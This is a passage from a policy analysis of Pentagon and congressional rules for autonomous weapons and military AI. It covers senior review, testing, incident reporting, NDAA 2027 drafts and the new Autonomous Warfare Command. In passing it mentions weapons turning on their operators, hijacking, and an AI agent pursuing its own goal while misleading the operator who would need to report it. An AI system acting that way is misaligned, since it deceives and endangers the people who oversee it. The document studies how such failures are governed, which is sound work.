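The rules are most complete for malfunction and adversary takeover, probably because testers can cause both on purpose. They can cut a link, broadcast false signals or park a friendly truck in front of the camera. They can't stage an escalation with an enemy's software in the same way. They could set two American systems against each other, but the directive doesn't specifically call for that.

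Parts of the defence act for fiscal 2026 cover AI that isn't a weapon. According to LawAI, an AI law research institute, the act requires a standard framework for assessing the AI models that the Pentagon already uses, and guidelines for buying new ones. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reports that it also requires a department-wide policy on using AI securely, with training to help staff spot weaknesses. The security policy mainly concerns intruders. The assessment framework could cover any of the five failure modes, depending on what officials decide to assess.

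### Senior review

All American weapons go through tests and management reviews. The Pentagon "requires something more" for many autonomous weapons, according to a 2023 release from DoD ManTech, its manufacturing technology programme. Three top officials must also approve these weapons at each of two points, in a process called senior review.

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
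| Who approves | The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs | The under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs |
| What they verify | A design that allows human judgment, limits the attack and accounts for risks to non-targets; a test plan; a preliminary legal review | Demonstrated performance, trained operators, a way to monitor changes, software that engineers can correct quickly; a completed legal review |

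Officials can therefore stop a bad design before the Pentagon spends most of the money, and can still refuse the finished weapon if it performs badly. The reviewers also have to consider what an enemy might do to the weapon. But neither list covers whether the supplier could disable it, or how it would behave against an opponent's autonomous weapons.

Four kinds of weapon don't need senior review:

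- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people aboard, against sudden or mass attacks;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels;
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as a device that stalls a boat's engine.

The two exemptions for supervised defences apply only to weapons that target equipment, not people. This limit works only if the weapon identifies its target correctly, which the Patriot computers failed to do in 2003. The engine-stalling device poses a different risk, because an enemy crew that suddenly lost power might think an attack had begun.

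An exempt weapon still has to pass the directive's tests and a legal review. But the service that wants the weapon is usually the first to judge whether it is exempt. The directive calls for a written record of that judgment before development and again before fielding. A working group of officials from across the Pentagon can advise, but only when a service or agency asks. A service that misclassified its own weapon might therefore never bring it before the reviewers.

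The deputy secretary of defence can also waive senior review "in cases of urgent military need". Any of the four officials who take part in the reviews may request a waiver. The separate testing rules still apply. The directive doesn't define urgency, set an end date for waivers or require anyone to announce them.

Nobody outside the government can easily tell how strict senior review is. A Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the department could not comment on the review "with regard to any particular weapon system". The reviewers may have rejected several dangerous designs or none. The Pentagon has good reasons to keep a weapon's weaknesses secret, but it could publish the number of approvals, refusals and waivers without revealing them.

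### The operational test office

Developmental tests show engineers whether a weapon meets its specification. In operational tests, troops use the weapon in conditions that resemble war. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who heads a small office under the defence secretary, sets the standards for operational tests of autonomous weapons and judges whether the weapons the office oversees meet them.

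The office also approves the test plans for major programmes and others it oversees. After fielding, it sets standards for collecting data and can order new tests when a software update gives a weapon a new behaviour. The services must test all their autonomous weapons, but a cheap drone outside the office's oversight may be tested only by the service that wants to buy it.

The Pentagon's budget request for fiscal 2027 would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, Liang reports. The office could then examine about a third as many weapons at the same cost per weapon, or examine the same number and spend about a third as much on each. The request came as the Pentagon was trying to buy far more drones and wanted new AI models in use within 30 days of their release, both of which would give testers more work.

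Better tools might make up for some of the loss. The directive encourages automated tests and simulation, which cost less than sending a ship to sea. The House Armed Services Committee's version of the defence bill would allow regional testing centres and expand near real-time monitoring of weapon platforms for cyber threats. These measures would give testers more sites and data, but they wouldn't replace an office that can tell a service its weapon isn't ready.

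The U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (2026), a bill from Senator Mark Kelly, would add to the office's duties by requiring it to certify every weapon that can attack without human supervision before anyone could field it. An independent red team would first have to attack the weapon with jamming, spoofing and other interference. The office would test the weapon again after any significant software update. It would also have 18 months to publish testing standards for AI in autonomous weapons.

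### The Senate committee's bill

The Senate Armed Services Committee addressed much of this concern in its draft defence act for fiscal 2027. It largely followed a bill from the Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed and took substantial parts from Kelly's. According to Liang, the committee's Republican majority accepted the language, in which the committee seeks more control over autonomous weapons but also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

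The draft would write the directive's standard of appropriate human judgment, and its review process, into law. The Pentagon, which can rewrite a directive on its own, would then need Congress to change them. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene in it or stop it. The system would need fail-safes that allow manual control. It would also have to give its controllers adequate monitoring data and keep records of the data and logic it used to select targets.

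Manual control may be impossible when an enemy has jammed the only link. Kelly's bill requires manual control when systems are "degraded, jammed, spoofed", but only "when appropriate given system design" and "to the maximum extent practicable". Without these qualifications the rule would ban many drones that the Pentagon already wants, but they also let the Pentagon argue that almost any drone complies. A rule that a drone must stop attacking when it loses its link would be easier to test, but it would let an enemy easily disarm the drone by jamming the link.

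The committee's draft would also create an incident repository for failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Kelly's more detailed version models the repository on aviation safety reporting and includes cases where a system selects the wrong target, even if nobody fires. A separate provision would let operators report concerns without fear of reprisal. A repository would have helped the Patriot crews of 2003 only if its findings had reached them. Kelly's bill would have the Pentagon share findings across the department.

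The repository could also record autonomous goal pursuit, because Kelly's definition includes any "unintended or anomalous" behaviour, whatever its cause. But someone would have to notice the behaviour to report it, and an operator misled by the agent might not.

The nuclear provision is firmer. It would forbid using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Like the Biden–Xi understanding, it covers only the decision itself, so it wouldn't stop AI from choosing nuclear targets, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed to ban in a separate bill.

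*Senate Bill 4784* (2026) lists sections on other failure modes. Two, on competition in AI procurement and on alternative models for the Pentagon's generative AI platform, would make suppliers easier to replace. Others cover security standards for AI agents and a strategy for "adversarial artificial intelligence". The same chapter also has a section on using agents "at scale and speed".

None of this was law in early December 2026, as far as public records show. The committee approved its draft by 18 votes to 9 on 10 June, according to Breaking Defense (2026) and Liang. On 14 July a motion to begin debating the bill in the full Senate failed because it won 50 votes to 46 and needed 60 (LegiScan, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, 2026). The House passed its own bill that month by four votes (Williams, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*, 2026). In mid-October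 Cooper and Burke were still comparing the House's bill with the Senate committee's draft (*Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026).

The two chambers would have to agree on a final text. The House version, as it left committee, required the Pentagon to update its own rules, taking into account many of the issues in the Senate draft, but gave it far more freedom to decide what those rules would say.

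### The missing rewrite of Directive 3000.09

President Trump had already ordered an update in a June memorandum, with a deadline in early September, but the Pentagon doesn't appear to have published one by early December. It may have missed the deadline or issued the update without making it public. The 2023 version remains the latest public one, so outsiders can't tell what the update changes.

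Before the deadline, a defence official told the Washington news site NOTUS that the military ensures "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the directive maintains this (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). The 2023 text doesn't, because it allows weapons that choose and attack targets on their own. Making the official's statement the rule would tighten Pentagon policy considerably. More likely, the official was counting a commander who decides beforehand to launch such a weapon as "in the loop".

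Senator Ruben Gallego feared that the Pentagon would move too fast. His office published a letter with six questions for Hegseth. He asked how the new directive would prevent autonomous systems from killing American troops, and whether the Pentagon had studied how an adversary might cause or exploit an accident to turn allies against American bases. The question about adversaries connects malfunction with enemy action in a way that the directive doesn't. An enemy could benefit from an American weapon's error by publicising the damage, even without hijacking the weapon.

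Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 revision, told NOTUS that he was less worried because the drafters had made the directive adaptable and because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. Commanders have a strong reason to reject a drone that might attack them, but Patriot crews in 2003 had just as strong a reason to want a reliable system and did not get one. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* for updating the directive's definitions without replacing them.

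### Who would oversee autonomous systems

While the rewrite was pending, Hegseth reorganised the people who would have to follow it. In July he created a post to manage uncrewed offensive and defensive systems, reporting directly to him (Williams 2026, *Under new management*). On 30 September he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's 12th combatant command (Peniston 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*).

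For now, a team called Project Agincourt is building the command. It is led by chief executive Owen West, a Marine Corps veteran and former energy trader who took leave from running the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, and chief operating officer Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL who led the development of uncrewed systems. Both report directly to Hegseth, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). The Pentagon plans to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and wants the command to begin operating by 1 October.

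A new combatant command needs authority from Congress. The Senate committee's draft has a section establishing a similar Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command, though Inside Unmanned Systems' *Senate Panel Would Authorize New Four-Star Command for Autonomous Systems* describes the section as permitting the command rather than requiring it. West and Strasiser's memo of 30 November says Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary", so if Congress passes nothing, he could still give the team some of a command's powers.

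The memo describes the command's mission as building and sustaining uncrewed capabilities rapidly and cheaply. The mission statement Vincent quotes does not mention preventing unintended engagements. Senior review and the test office's role under the 2023 directive would still apply, and the reported plan does not move either into the new command. That separation is useful because a headquarters that has to field drones quickly would be a poor judge of whether they were ready.

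Hegseth also wants the command to have "service-like authorities", which could include buying its own weapons. The 2023 directive makes the military departments, Special Operations Command, and the defence agencies and field activities responsible for submitting weapons for senior review. It doesn't name the new command, which did not exist yet. The command's weapons would still need approval, but the Pentagon would have to decide who must request it, which it could do with one sentence in the unpublished rewrite of the directive.

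### Does the way officials imagine failure shape the rules?

A rule that resembles one of the fears in the table of failure modes may have another origin. To show that the fear influenced the officials who wrote the rule, an analyst should establish that the fear came first, that the rule deals with something particular to that fear, and that other explanations account for the rule less well.

Supplier denial meets this test best. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms in February 2026. On 2 March, a senior official warned in a memorandum that the company might disable Claude during operations. A clause against such interference followed in NSPM-11 on 5 June.

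The order of events fits the idea that an imagined failure shaped the rule about switching systems off, and the rule's content is stronger evidence. Anthropic had refused a contract term, but the January "any lawful use" rule had already dealt with that. The company apparently had no way to switch off the model the Pentagon was using. The new rule therefore responded more to what officials imagined Anthropic might do next than to anything it had done. A careful buyer might have wanted the clause anyway, since companies run some models on their own computers and could switch those off. But the Pentagon had bought AI for years without a public rule like it.

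The January contract term fits less well, because it came before the memorandum that described the danger. It is easier to explain as a dispute over who decides how the military uses a product. The fear of an off switch later gave officials a stronger argument for a position they already held.

The rules requiring an off switch in the military's own hands came before the warnings that might seem to have prompted them. The Pentagon adopted the principle that people must be able to deactivate AI that behaves in unintended ways more than three years before Colonel Hamilton told his story, in May 2023, of a drone that attacks its operator. The Senate committee approved its text on stopping a system seven weeks before the UK AI Security Institute's hacking test.

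Older safety practice explains the off switch better than new stories about AI do. Engineers gave machines emergency stops long before anyone worried about drones that learn. The directive requires designers to follow Military Standard 882E, the Pentagon's general standard for system safety, and a separate instruction on cybersecurity. The directive's list of causes of failure has barely changed since 2012, and an official called the 2023 revision "a clarification", according to Army Recognition. This history is enough to explain most of the rules on malfunction and hijacking.

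The law of war explains other parts of the rules. A military lawyer would ask about an autonomous weapon's effect on bystanders whatever failures officials feared, and the directive requires a legal review of every weapon it covers. But the law of war has little to do with whether a company can withdraw its model or how quickly a supplier must patch it.

Single incidents may explain when rules appear. NOTUS reports that early in the 2026 war with Iran, American forces mistakenly struck a girls' school that outdated data reportedly labelled as a military site. Several senators proposed limits on military AI in the following months, and the timing suggests that the war prompted them to act. Most of what they proposed predates the war. The standard of human judgment dates from 2012, and members of both parties proposed the nuclear ban in 2023. Records of targeting data would help investigators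 after a strike like the one on the school, but Liang's account of the Senate draft includes no requirement to check how old the data are.

Politics may matter as much as the strike. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) describes a year of public disagreement and frustration between Congress and the Pentagon. A legislator who distrusts a defence secretary has reason to turn his directive into law, even if she agrees with it. This would explain why the committee copied so much existing policy instead of writing rules for new failures.

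Industrial interests could explain the provisions on competition. In its summary of the bill, the Senate Armed Services Committee says it wants to "drive considerable competition in our defense industrial base" and revive American manufacturing. Those aims would favour having several AI suppliers even if nobody feared that one might refuse. They explain NSPM-11's clause on disabling systems much less well, because the clause restricts every AI company and gives none an obvious advantage.

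The speed of competition mostly explains where rules are weak. In its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee complains of "the lagging pace of acquisitions". A spokesperson said the Pentagon's counter-drone task force "will not accept a slow-moving bureaucracy" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). By 10 November, Hegseth had corrected and reissued guidance to shorten the approvals for buying and fielding counter-drone weapons (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

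Officials push for speed partly out of fear too, because they imagine losing a war to an enemy who fields drones sooner. That fear and the fear of losing control place competing demands on the same schedules and testers. A base under drone attack needs weapons quickly, and waiting for a perfect one could get people killed. But supervised weapons that defend such a base are already exempt from senior review, so faster approval would mainly have to come from the ordinary testing and purchasing steps that still apply.
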